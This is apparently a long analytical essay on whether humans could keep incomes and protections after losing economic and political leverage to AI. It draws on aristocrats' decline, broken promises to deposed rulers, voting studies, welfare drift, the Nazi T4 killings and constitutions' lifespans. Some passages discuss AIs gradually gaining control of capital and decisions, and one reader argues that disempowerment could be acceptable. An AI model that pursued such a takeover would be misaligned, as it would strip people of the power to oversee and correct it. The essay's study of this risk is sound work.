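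They are clearly right that the aristocrats declined in relative terms, but in absolute terms the aristocrats did better than Duvenaud suggests, at least for the first hundred years of industrialisation. Farm rents were much higher in the 1870s than before it began. English landowners generally owned the coal under their fields, and they could sell land to railways or lease it to builders. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family grew enormously rich by developing its fields in what became the West End of London. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that until about 1880 more than half the very richest people in Britain were landowners.

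Many of them then became poorer. Railways and steamships brought cheap American grain, the price of wheat roughly halved between the 1870s and the 1890s, and rents fell. In 1894 Parliament introduced a new tax on estates at death, and its top rate rose from 8% to 40% by 1919 and 80% by 1949. Families who owned only farmland struggled, and a great many sold their land after the First World War. Those with city land or mining royalties had other income to rely on.

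Even so, the losses were far from total. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. The economists Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames through English probate records and found that descendants of the mid-nineteenth-century rich were still richer than average about five generations later.

Someone who cares only about living standards could find this reassuring. One reader goes further in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, arguing that a peaceful loss of power to AIs needn't be bad if AIs matter morally too. The reader compares people who want to prevent it with aristocrats who might have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution to protect their rank.

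Landowners' shrinking share of the economy didn't in itself make them poorer, but it helped other people to tax them. They had dominated Parliament, and their hold weakened as other people grew richer and gained the vote. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget with new taxes on land and high incomes. It accepted the budget the next year, and in 1911 it lost its power to block money bills. The heaviest death duties came after that.

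Humans could go through the same sequence with fewer ways to cope. An aristocrat whose rents collapsed could send his son to work in a bank or marry him to an American heiress, and he still had a vote, or at least a seat in the Lords. Someone whose labour is worthless can rely only on their assets continuing to rise, as the aristocrat's did at first.

### Whether owning capital would be enough

Millidge gives several reasons why owners of existing capital fall behind when an economy changes quickly. New kinds of capital appear, as factories did, and grow faster than the old kinds. In the AI economy these might be computing power or the AI systems themselves. Investors could try to own a share of everything, but he points out that even today nobody can buy into every start-up, and much of the growth comes from new firms that need little outside money.

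His less familiar argument is about information. To keep all the gains, landowners would have had to charge each industrialist exactly what the site was worth to him. But they knew only what a field could grow, not what a factory could earn there. Industrialists did know, so they kept part of the gains and reinvested it. AIs that understood the new economy better than their human investors could do the same.

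These leaks compound. If 1% of the existing owners' share passes to newcomers in each round of investment, the old owners have 37% of their original share left after 100 rounds. The same formula gives a 37% chance of surviving a century at a 1% annual hazard, but here the loss is certain and gradual. Millidge thinks the real leak is much larger and incumbents probably capture less than half of new value.

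However, humans can become enormously wealthy even as their share shrinks. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year and human-owned capital by 27%. After 50 years, humans own 31% of what they would have owned had they kept pace, but their capital is worth about 155,000 times as much as at the start. Only things whose prices rose as fast as the economy, such as land, would become harder for them to afford.

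The opposite prediction is that shares would not change. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* sets out the argument, which comes from another blog. If everybody has equally good AI investment advisers, everybody earns the same return, so whoever is rich at the start stays rich for ever. This seems plausible as long as AIs only advise. Millidge's leaks require AIs that can keep some of what they earn, as he acknowledges when he recommends preventing self-supporting AI populations from emerging. The industrialists who overtook the landowners began with their own labour and skill, and they could save what they earned because nobody else had a claim to it. An AI can't build up capital this way if its owner takes all its earnings.

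That is a better answer to the dilution argument than to Millidge's last point, which is about control. Shareholders already have little say in how managers run a company, because they own small pieces of many companies and know little about any of them. If AIs were the managers, humans could own everything on paper while the AIs decided what to build, whom to lobby and how much to pay out. Because the AIs could stop the dividends, that income would be much more like a privy purse than a forest. Millidge suspects that the point of no return could come well before humans lost their majority of the shares.

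### A rough estimate of the hazard

Payers ended their original arrangements with the samurai, the Qing court and the Indian princes on worse terms after 5, 13 and 22 years respectively. If each of these counts as a loss, there were three losses in 40 years, or a hazard of 7.5% a year. At that rate, a new promise would have about a 46% chance of lasting ten years and almost no chance of lasting a century. With only three losses, the hazard could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 22% a year from statistical uncertainty alone.

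Adding the British monarchy brings the total to three losses in 306 years, or 1% a year. The German settlement of 1926 can count as two cases, with a loss after 19 years in the east and none after a century in the west. The rate then hardly changes, but the calculation now combines promises and property.

The estimate also depends heavily on the starting date. The samurai stipends lasted five years under the central government, but some families had been receiving them since the early 1600s. Counting from 1603 lowers the hazard for the three failed promises from 7.5% to 1%. Counting from when the central government took over the stipends seems right for this purpose, because the samurai were armed and employed before then.

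The worst problem is that the sample favors famous cases. The Qing and Indian promises are famous partly because of how they ended, while a pension that a government quietly pays for 150 years appears in few history books. One such pension goes to the Prince of Arcot in southern India, whose family had already lost its territory to the British. It dates from around 1870, and the Indian government kept paying it after 1971 because it wasn't a privy purse. Including it would lower the hazard from 1% to about 0.65%, and there may be dozens of others like it. But many other promises must have failed so early that hardly anybody remembers them, and including those would raise the estimate.

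These cases support only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the risk of a promise failing, between 1% and 10% a year for payments to people who have given up their function, and perhaps less for property protected by strong allies. They can't show whether that risk is constant, because a mixture of weak promises that fail within 25 years and strong ones that last for centuries would fit the table just as well.

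The former ruling classes recovered less than the Native nations did. The samurai never got their stipends back, and the Indian princes lost in court. Puyi became an emperor again in 1934, in Manchuria, but only because the Japanese army wanted a puppet there.

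## Poor, disabled and voteless people in modern states

Samurai and princes got their incomes in return for giving up power, but most people without power never had any to trade. In modern states they include children, people with severe mental disabilities and foreigners who cannot vote, and at times they have included poor people and whole racial groups. Governments keep much better records on these groups than on deposed princes, so researchers can measure how a group's treatment changes as it gains or loses leverage.

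### What a vote is worth

After the American Civil War, Black men in the South voted in large numbers. In 1876, about three-quarters of those eligible in Louisiana and South Carolina turned out. But between 1870 and 1910, eleven Southern states introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules designed to stop them. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) measured the effects by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar farms and labour markets but different voting rules.

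Poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered total turnout by 8% to 22%. The number of teachers per child fell by 10% to 23% in Black schools and did not change significantly in white schools. Farmland values rose by 3.5%, even though the Black population fell by 4%. Using a model of the local economy, Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%.

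Black Southerners lost the vote after outsiders stopped defending it. The federal government was still prosecuting election fraud and violence in the South in the early 1890s, but in 1894 Congress repealed the laws behind these prosecutions. Northern Republicans had other priorities by then and let it happen. They had defended Black voters out of both sympathy and self-interest, since most Black voters supported their party, but even together these motives lasted only about a generation.

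Congress took another 71 years to pass the Voting Rights Act, which ended the South's literacy tests. By then millions of Black people had moved north, where they could vote and both parties wanted their support. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) compared the Southern states that still had literacy tests in 1965 with those that didn't. The tests had mainly kept Black people from voting, so ending them should have made the most difference in counties with many Black residents. Over the next 15 years, the change raised state funding per person by about 5% for every ten percentage points in a county's Black population share. For the average county in a state that had used the tests, the gain was 12.4%. Nearly three-quarters of this kind of funding went to education.

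Hardly any of the politicians who controlled this money were Black, so Black voters hadn't simply replaced hostile politicians with sympathetic ones. George Wallace became governor of Alabama in 1963 promising to keep segregation forever. At his next inauguration, in 1971, he said the state belonged to Black and white people alike. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but the new Black voters also gave him a good electoral reason to change his position.

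In Brazil, poor people gained political influence almost by accident. Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, though 23% of adults couldn't read or write a simple note. The electoral authority introduced voting machines with a keypad and photographs of the candidates, mainly to make counting faster and cheaper. Invalid votes fell, which the machines' head designer later called "a surprise".

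Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for every municipality in 1998, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compared municipalities just above and just below this cutoff and found that the machines reduced invalid votes by more than 10% of turnout. States where most people lived in large municipalities got most of their new valid votes in 1998, while the others got most of theirs in 2002. Health spending also rose earlier in the first group of states than in the second.

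The voting machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of Brazil's electorate. Fujiwara estimates that this raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34% over eight years. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by seven percentage points, and their rate of low-weight births fell by half a percentage point, or about 7%. Nothing similar happened to educated mothers, who relied less on public health care. *Free or fair elections?* finds that the machines also reduced cheating during the count, so some of the improvement may have come from more honest elections.

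Grant Miller studied a much larger group of new voters in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, so he could check whether policy and child deaths changed when women gained the vote. Legislators immediately began voting differently, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of this money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The fall was entirely in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene helps prevent, which makes general prosperity a less likely cause.

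These studies make it hard to believe that a group's treatment depends mainly on how decision-makers feel about it. In Alabama and Brazil, treatment improved as soon as politicians needed the group's votes. But the effects are fairly modest. Black Southerners who lost the vote lost only part of what they had. They still had some leverage, because landowners needed their labour and they could leave. Nobody has measured what happens to people who lose their vote, the value of their labour and their freedom to leave all at once.

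### How a benefit shrinks without a repeal

The political scientist Jacob Hacker argued in the early 2000s that much of the decline in American social protection had come from policy drift, in which a rule stays the same while circumstances change around it. The federal minimum wage, for example, stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than 15 years after 2009, while prices kept rising. Drift lets opponents weaken a popular programme without winning a vote to repeal it. They only have to block updates, which the American system makes easy. Drift is especially dangerous for people without leverage, since someone has to push for every update.

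Until 1996 the US federal government paid a share of whatever the states spent on cash aid for poor families, without limit. Congress then replaced that programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives the states a fixed annual grant. The grant, about $16.5 billion, is based on federal spending in the early to mid-1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026), the original law fixed the grant only until 2002, but Congress has kept extending it without adjusting for inflation or population. The current extension runs to the end of 2026.

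The Congressional Research Service calculates elsewhere that inflation cut the grant's value by 49% between 1997 and 2024, or about 2.5% a year. States must also spend a minimum amount of their own money, and inflation has halved the value of that minimum too, according to the anti-poverty organisation CLASP (2026).

Families lost even more because states moved money away from cash aid. *Thirty Years of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (Lower-Basch, 2026) explains that the 1996 law let states use the money for a broad set of other purposes. They now spend much of it on things like child care, pre-kindergarten and tax credits. Assistance, which is mostly cash, made up 71% of spending in 1995 and 24% in 2024. If total spending also lost half its real value, real spending on assistance fell by about five-sixths.

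According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that supports more generous aid, 68 families received cash aid for every 100 families in poverty in 1996. By 2023, the number had fallen to 21. CBPP also reports that 20 states spent 10% or less of their TANF money on basic assistance in 2024.

Policy drift can't explain all of this, because Congress openly repealed poor families' entitlement to aid in 1996, and states have since chosen to spend the money on other things. The decline also began before the block grant. CBPP found that between 1970 and 1996, benefits under the old programme lost more than 40% of their real value in two-thirds of the states, even though the federal government shared the cost of every payment. But fixed grants do seem vulnerable in general. CBPP's *History Shows That Block-Granting Low-Income Programs Leads to Large Funding Declines*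 finds that combined funding for 15 block grants fell by 28% in real terms between 2000 and 2025.

Supporters of the 1996 law would say it was meant to shrink the welfare rolls by getting parents into work, and to some extent it may have done so. *Thirty Years of Evidence Show TANF Policies Reduced Access to Cash Assistance* (Trisi, 2026) reviews randomised trials of 11 earlier pilot programmes, in which some families had to meet a work requirement and others didn't. On average, the requirement lowered poverty by 2.1 percentage points but raised deep poverty (income below half the poverty line) by 2.9 points. Employment rose at first in eight of the pilots, but by the fifth year, people without the requirement were at least as likely to be working in five of those eight. Trisi works for CBPP and opposes the requirements, but it is hard to dismiss randomised trials on those grounds.

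Poor American families have also gained other protections, so cash aid alone is a badly misleading measure of how they have been treated. The research organisation Child Trends found that child poverty fell by 59% between 1993 and 2019 once taxes and benefits are counted. But one of the biggest sources of new help was the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes only to people with earnings. Parents without jobs gained much less, which is discouraging for a future in which hardly anyone has a job.

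### The cuts of 2025

In July 2025 Congress openly made much larger cuts. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, expected the new law to reduce federal spending on Medicaid, the health programme for poor and disabled people, by roughly $900 billion over ten years. It also expected the law to cut nearly $190 billion from SNAP, the main food-aid programme, and to leave about 10 million more people without health insurance by 2034.

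The law introduced a work requirement in Medicaid, which Trisi describes as the first of its kind, and extended SNAP's existing work rules to more parents and older adults. It also took benefits away from some immigrants whom the United States had accepted on humanitarian grounds. The new SNAP rules were in force by October 2026, but most states don't have to apply the Medicaid requirement until January 2027, two months after the congressional elections.

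People over 65 did better under the same law, which left their Social Security pensions alone and gave many of them a temporary tax deduction of up to $6,000. Congress passed the law under a special budget procedure that doesn't allow changes to Social Security, so their voting power isn't the whole explanation. But an earlier Congress wrote that restriction, and food aid has no such protection.

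Immigrants who can't vote can regain benefits they have lost. In 1996 Congress took disability and old-age benefits away from most legal immigrants. The next year, after a public outcry, it restored them to most of the people who had been receiving them. Many of these people had relatives who were citizens and could vote.

### Whether popular programmes are safer

In the 1990s, the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had cut the welfare state much less than they wanted to because big programmes create their own defenders. Millions of people know what they would lose from a cut and have organisations to represent them, while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers. When Reagan proposed lower Social Security benefits for people who retired early, the Senate rejected the idea by 96 votes to none.

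Politicians who want to cut benefits try to avoid blame, for example by delaying the cuts or making them hard to notice. In 1980 Thatcher's government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with earnings and tied it to prices. The pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth over the next three decades. Pensioners were numerous and voted, which didn't protect them from this slow loss but did help them later. In 2011 the government restored the link to earnings and added a guarantee that the pension would rise by at least 2.5% a year. People on cash aid in America have had no comparable recovery.

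Scholars also disagree about whether programmes for everybody last better than programmes for the poor. In 1998 the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that countries which aimed benefits narrowly at the poor ended up redistributing less. Middle-class voters had little reason to support a programme that gave them nothing, so its budget stayed small. Korpi and Palme found this pattern in data from 11 rich countries, mostly from the mid-1980s.

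Later research has weakened their case without settling it. Lane Kenworthy found that the pattern had largely disappeared by the 2000s, and Ive Marx and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2013 with more countries. Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël replied in 2018 that the pattern still holds if one measures how programmes are designed rather than who receives the money. Pierson himself doubted that programmes for the poor had done clearly worse under Reagan and Thatcher. Most of these tests measure how much a country redistributes at a single point in time, so they are only indirect evidence about how long a programme will last.

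Even if Korpi and Palme are right, their result might not help humans much in an AI-run economy. Universal programmes are supposed to be safe because they include people with political power. If no human had any, an income paid to every human would be as politically weak as a programme for the poor. To be protected by universality, humans would have to share a programme with the AI systems that could defend it.

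### The killing of disabled people in Germany

Germany introduced national health insurance in 1883, and by the 1920s it had one of the most developed welfare systems in the world. Within seven years of Hitler coming to power, the same state was killing disabled people in gas chambers. The persecution began with a July 1933 law on compulsory sterilisation, under which doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. In August 1939 the government told doctors and midwives to report infants with serious disabilities. Staff in special hospital wards then killed at least 5,000 of these children with drugs or by starving them, and some estimates are twice as high.

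In October 1939 Hitler signed a note authorising certain doctors to end the lives of patients they considered incurable. He backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The operation became known as T4, after the address of its Berlin office, Tiergartenstrasse 4. Institutions had to fill in a form for each patient, covering the diagnosis, the length of stay and whether the patient could do useful work. Medical assessors then decided who should die, usually without seeing the patients. Buses took those chosen to one of six killing centres, where staff gassed them, burned the bodies and sent the families false death certificates. The organisers counted 70,273 victims by August 1941.

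Historians who have studied the surviving files find that the ability to work was one of the most important factors in whether a patient lived or died. Patients who worked were cheaper to keep, and one of the organisers' statisticians calculated that the killings would save 885 million marks over ten years. Their work gave patients no leverage, because they couldn't withhold it until somebody promised to spare them.

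Killing the patients remained murder under German law, because Hitler wanted secrecy and refused to issue a law permitting it. One judge, Lothar Kreyssig, filed a criminal complaint against a leader of the programme. When officials showed him Hitler's note, he answered that it wasn't a law, and the government forced him to retire. The patients were therefore killed while the law against murder was still in force. A court can still help people by enforcing an old treaty years later, but enforcing this law later could not help the patients who had died.

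Secrecy soon broke down. Some families were told that a relative had died of appendicitis, years after the relative's appendix had been removed, and people living near the killing centres could see the smoke. Several clergymen complained privately in 1940. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, condemned the killings in a sermon, and people passed copies around the country. Three weeks later Hitler ordered an end to the gassing of patients. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced this decision, because the organisers had by then reached their original target of about 70,000 deaths. But the regime was fighting a major war and had reason to worry about morale. If the protests did lead Hitler to stop the gassing, it was because he needed the support of the patients' relatives and fellow Catholics.

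Even then, staff carried on killing disabled children, and from 1942 doctors and nurses in many ordinary institutions killed adults by starvation or overdose. Some of the T4 staff went on to run death camps in occupied Poland. Estimates of the total number of disabled people killed, including in occupied countries, range from 200,000 to 300,000, so the gassings that Hitler ended account for only about a quarter to a third of the deaths. There had also been no comparable protest in 1940, when the organisers collected Jewish patients and killed them whether or not they could work.

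Such killing is not a typical risk of living in a welfare state. Sweden and the United States also sterilised tens of thousands of people, but neither went on to kill them. If we count about 20 countries with developed welfare systems for a century each, one case in 2,000 country-years gives a hazard of 0.05% a year, at which a protection has a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years. With only one case, the true hazard could be anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.3% a year. That whole range is below the 1% to 10% for promised incomes. Governments seem far more willing to stop paying people than to kill them. However, disabled people in all these countries had relatives with at least some leverage, so the estimate may be too low for people without such relatives.

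Protection returned because foreign armies defeated the Nazi regime, something nobody inside an institution could have done. The German parliament did not formally recognise the victims of the killings and sterilisations as victims of Nazi persecution until January 2025.

### Protection through other people

The best evidence against the argument from compounding risk is that some groups have gained protection over the past two centuries without ever having much leverage. The British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle, horses and sheep cruelly in 1822, but didn't pass a comparable law for children until 1889. Neither group could vote for these laws or threaten anyone who opposed them, and both have far more legal protection now than they did then.

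In the United States, campaigners for infant health formed a national association in 1909, and their work helped bring about the federal Children's Bureau in 1912, according to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*. In 1921, just after all American women gained the vote, Congress began paying for clinics and home visits for mothers and babies. Historians think many members voted for this because they feared how women would vote otherwise. By the end of the decade it was clear that women didn't vote as a bloc, and politicians no longer feared their response. Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, even though babies still had advocates.

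Children can also benefit from voters who have no particular wish to help them. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, found that Black children who grew up entirely under women's suffrage got about 0.9 more years of schooling, on top of an average of 5.2. Most Black women in the South still couldn't vote, so Southern Black children gained mainly through white women's votes. Some Black women's organisations persuaded white women's organisations to ask for money for Black children, but much of the gain probably came from ordinary increases in school budgets. When local school spending in the South rose by 10%, spending rose by 10% on white schools and by 5% to 6% on Black schools.

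A powerless group can therefore benefit simply because it shares a school system with people who have power. In this case, its percentage increase was a little over half theirs, from a lower starting point. Kose and colleagues also found no rise in Southern Black people's earnings to match their extra schooling.

Women in office, like women voters, may help children. In *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020) found that deaths of children under five fell in Brazilian municipalities that elected a female mayor, and when women's share of seats in state and federal legislatures reached 20%. These are associations, and places that elect more women may also be improving in other ways.

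Parents did much of the campaigning for people with severe disabilities. American parents founded a national association in 1950, and in the early 1970s they won court cases over children whom schools had turned away. By Congress's count, a million disabled children were getting no public schooling. In 1975 Congress gave every disabled child a right to free education. That right has lasted for half a century, although Congress also promised to pay up to 40% of the extra cost and has never paid even half of that.

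Some disabled people also had leverage of their own. In 1977 a group of them occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly a month, until the government signed rules against discrimination. Those rules also cover people who could never have joined an occupation. The definition of the group matters here because disabled people as a whole were not powerless, and the most helpless among them gained from belonging to the group.

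Animals are a better test because they can never protest on their own behalf. They have still gained some protections, even against commercial interests. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters voted for a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. The European Union has banned the barest type of battery cage for hens since 2012. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose an end to cages for other farm animals by 2023, but it missed the deadline.

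On the whole, though, animals have done best where people give up little to protect them. The main American animal welfare law doesn't apply to animals raised for food, and the federal law on humane slaughter leaves out chickens, which make up most of the land animals Americans eat. Worldwide, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them from factory farms, which didn't exist in 1822. Many countries now treat cruelty to a single horse as a crime but let an industry confine millions of hens for profit. Kind feelings also aren't a very reliable guide to who will be safe. The Nazi government passed one of the strictest animal protection laws in the world in November 1933, four months after its sterilisation law.

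### Whether humans would have advocates

It is hard to find a case where relatives, campaigners and sympathetic voters played no part in this protection, though nobody can say exactly how much of it came from them. These advocates all had something that politicians or employers wanted. If AI took away every human's leverage at once, parents could still love their children and campaign for them, but nobody in charge would need to listen. Humans would then need advocates among the AI systems or whoever else still had power.

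It is unclear why AIs would identify with humans. Every voter has been a child, and almost any voter could become disabled or have a disabled grandchild. An AI wouldn't have these reasons for sympathy. But people have protected horses without expecting to become one. AIs that learn from human writing might also absorb a good deal of sympathy for the people who wrote it, though that writing contains plenty of contempt for people too.

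Advocates can win reforms without being a majority. Only a few per cent of people in rich countries are vegetarians, but small groups of campaigners have persuaded many more people to support modest animal welfare reforms. If even 2% of AI decision-makers cared strongly about humans and the rest had no strong objection, that might be enough to maintain a protection that required few resources. The treatment of farm animals suggests that it wouldn't be enough if many of the others gained from removing the protection.

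Wild animals may be the closest comparison for humans living on land that would be useful to a machine economy. They have no votes and mostly no owners, and their land is useful to farmers and builders. Governments have nevertheless set aside about 17% of the world's land as protected areas, partly because people like animals and enjoy or depend on nature. Many of these areas still allow farming or logging, and the wildlife populations in WWF's global index shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2020. Humans protected for similar reasons might keep a reserve and still lose most of what they have now.

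## How long institutions last and whether their hazard falls with age

The historical cases so far are too few to show whether a protection gets safer as it ages. There seems to be no large dataset of protections for powerless people, but researchers have dated the beginnings and ends of hundreds of constitutions, empires and states, so this section uses those as a proxy. If their risk of ending falls sharply with age, the argument's premise that the risk to protections does not decline enough may be false.

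### Constitutions

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to list every new constitution in every independent state since 1789. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force when their data ended in 2006. They counted a constitution as ended if a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's own amendment rules. They used survival analysis, which takes account of constitutions still in force as well as those that have ended.

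The average constitution lasted 17 years, and half had ended by age 18. About 7% lasted less than two years. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same three researchers, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

If the hazard were constant, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean a 3.6% chance of failure each year, which would leave 2.6% of constitutions after a century. Real constitutions do a little better because their hazard falls. In the 2007 paper, 19% were still in force at age 50 (25% elsewhere in the paper), compared with the 15% that a constant hazard would have left. The average hazard works out at about 3.8% a year up to age 18, and between 2% and 3% a year from then until 50.

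Elkins and colleagues found that a constitution's risk of ending doesn't fall steadily with age. The risk peaked at around ten years and again at around 35, and constitutions hardly began to stabilize before 50. Too few lasted beyond 50 years to say much about the risk after that. Sweden's constitution lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974.

*Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009) includes a passage from the book that describes a single peak instead. The hazard rises to about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at age 15 and falls to 20 per 1,000 by age 50. These rates are inconsistent with a 19-year median, because if the hazard never exceeded 2.7%, at least 59% of constitutions would survive to age 19. The level of the hazard is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts it is still about 2% or more at middle age.

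To analyse the causes of failure, the 2007 paper used a Weibull curve, in which the hazard is proportional to some power of age. A Weibull curve that matches the survival figures at 18 and 50 years leaves 5% to 11% of constitutions after a century, and at most about 0.003% after 1,000 years. A Weibull hazard can keep falling for ever, but never fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite. Using the curve therefore assumes that no constitution is permanently safe, so the result isn't evidence for that claim.

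### Empires and premodern states

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifetimes averaged about 220 years, and a constant hazard fitted them well. Under a constant hazard, an empire that has lasted 200 years is as likely to end in the next year as one that has lasted 20. Two more complicated curves fitted better, but Arbesman saw no good reason to prefer them without a tested theory of why empires end.

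Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, analyzed how long 168 empires from the last five thousand years lasted. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted more than 210. He found no statistically significant departure from a constant hazard but points out that this doesn't prove the hazard was constant. He also took the average for the constant-hazard curve from the same data, which made the test easier to pass.

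| Sample | Typical lifetime | Constant hazard per year | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutions | Median 19 years | 3.6% | 2.6% | Practically zero |
| 41 ancient empires | Mean 220 years | 0.45% | 63% | 1% |
| 168 empires | Mean 298 years | 0.34% | 71% | 3.5% |

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that states may lose resilience through environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity or rulers who take too much. The study used a list of 324 states and found much the same pattern in a second database of 291 societies (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024).

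Part of this rise could come from gaps in the record, since a state that collapsed after five years may have left nothing for historians to find. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) also includes only states whose institutions could function without relying on a ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might therefore be left out, which would make young states look safer than they were.

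None of these studies of empires and states found that the hazard fell with age. The same is true of individual rulers, at least in China. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, with a half-life of ten years. At the 5% risk per successor used earlier, a promise by one of these emperors would have had an even chance of lasting about 200 years.

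### Democracies that become secure

The best evidence against the premise comes from democracies. A 2008 study by the political scientist Milan Svolik allowed for two kinds of democracy: consolidated ones, which face no further risk of returning to dictatorship, and the rest, which may have survived only because circumstances were favourable. Svolik estimated how likely a democracy was to be consolidated and, separately, how soon the others failed. He concluded that many existing democracies were consolidated, and that earlier studies had underestimated the risk of early failure and overestimated the risk of late failure.

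In Svolik's model, unlike in a Weibull curve, the chance of survival can level off above zero. But nobody has observed secure democracies for long enough to tell a hazard of zero from a very small one. If 30 of them had each lasted 50 years without failing, that record would still be compatible with a hazard of up to about 0.2% a year, and at that rate only 14% would survive for 1,000 years.

In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik later separated two ways democracies end, military coups and takeovers by elected leaders. He found that new democracies eventually become much safer from coups, but not from takeovers by elected leaders, which may now be the bigger danger. Rau and Stokes write in *Reply to Fiscella* (2025) that threats to democracy used to come mostly from coups, but that democratic erosion has increased markedly over the past 25 years.

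A powerless population faces much the same danger, since those already in charge are the most able to take away its protection. The risk that falls with age in Svolik's data is therefore the less relevant one. The democracies he studied also had citizens who could vote, strike and refuse to obey, and some of their security may have depended on those powers.

### Why an observed hazard can fall

When older institutions fail less often than young ones, it may be because institutions grow stronger as officials get used to the rules, people plan their lives around them, and breaking them becomes more embarrassing. It may also be because the weak ones fail first, as in the earlier example of fragile and robust protections. Demographers have the same difficulty telling these explanations apart when they study people. They call a person's risk of death relative to others in the population frailty,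 and *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of medieval Londoners, points out that hidden differences in frailty can make patterns of mortality hard to interpret.

Suppose half of all new protections have a 6% chance of failing each year and the other half have a 1% chance. The average hazard among the surviving protections then falls from 3.5% to 1.35% over 50 years. An observer might see the same fall if all protections started alike and grew stronger with age.

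The explanations imply different survival chances if somebody guarantees a new protection for its first 50 years. If protections grow stronger with age, it will then have a 57% chance of surviving the next 50. If they only differ in strength from the start, the chance is 33%, because the guarantee has only delayed the failure of the weak ones.

An ordinary new protection therefore has better prospects if institutions strengthen with age, because it can then become safe over time. If old institutions are safer only because the weak ones failed first, a weak new protection won't become safer by waiting. People designing a protection could still benefit if they knew what made the strong institutions strong and could copy it. This might be impossible for a powerless population, since that strength could come from leverage the population lacks.

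At least some of the observed fall in constitutions' hazard must come from the early loss of weak ones, because lifespans differ so much between regions. If two equally large groups had constant hazards, one with the Latin American average lifespan of 12.4 years and the other with the Western European average of 32, their combined hazard would be about 4.9% a year up to the age of 18 and 3.9% between 18 and 50. This fall of about a fifth would match the smaller estimate of the real fall, even though no constitution had grown stronger.

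By the same reasoning, the early loss of weak empires should have made the observed hazard fall, since some empires were surely sturdier than others from the beginning. If the hazard stayed constant instead, individual empires were probably becoming more vulnerable as they aged.

Crises make the record still harder to interpret. Disasters such as wars and famines kill the weak and weaken the survivors, and Vaupel, Yashin and Manton (1987) showed that these two effects on human death rates influence each other. Suppose 500 fragile protections have a 4% yearly hazard and 500 robust ones have a 0.5% yearly hazard. A crisis destroys half of the fragile protections and a tenth of the robust ones, and doubles the hazard of the remaining robust ones. The average hazard then falls from 2.25% to 2.07%, even though no protection has become safer and most of the survivors face twice the hazard they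 did before.

### Very old promises

Some promises have lasted far longer than any of these averages. In 1648 the Lekdijk Bovendams, a Dutch water board that maintained dikes, borrowed 1,000 guilders and promised to pay 5% interest for ever. Yale University bought the bond in 2003 and in 2015 collected 12 years of interest, €136.20, from the board's successor.

The board has kept its promise only in a weak sense. It cut the bond's interest rate to 3.5% and then 2.5% in the 17th century, and inflation has further reduced what the interest can buy. The original 50 guilders a year would have paid a labourer for perhaps two months, while the €11.35 it pays now would buy lunch. Anyone who had depended on it for a living would have lost their protection centuries ago.

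Endowments for poor people have sometimes done better. Jakob Fugger, a rich banker, founded the Fuggerei in Augsburg in 1521 to house poor Catholics. Its residents still pay a yearly rent of €0.88. Bombing destroyed much of it in 1944, but the foundation, which gets most of its income from forests, rebuilt it. The Hospital of St Cross in Winchester has housed poor men since the 1130s. In the 19th century its master, the Earl of Guilford, kept much of its income for himself until a court ruled against him in 1853. Both recovered from serious losses, which counts against the premise of no recovery, but the people who restored them were outsiders with money or access to the courts.

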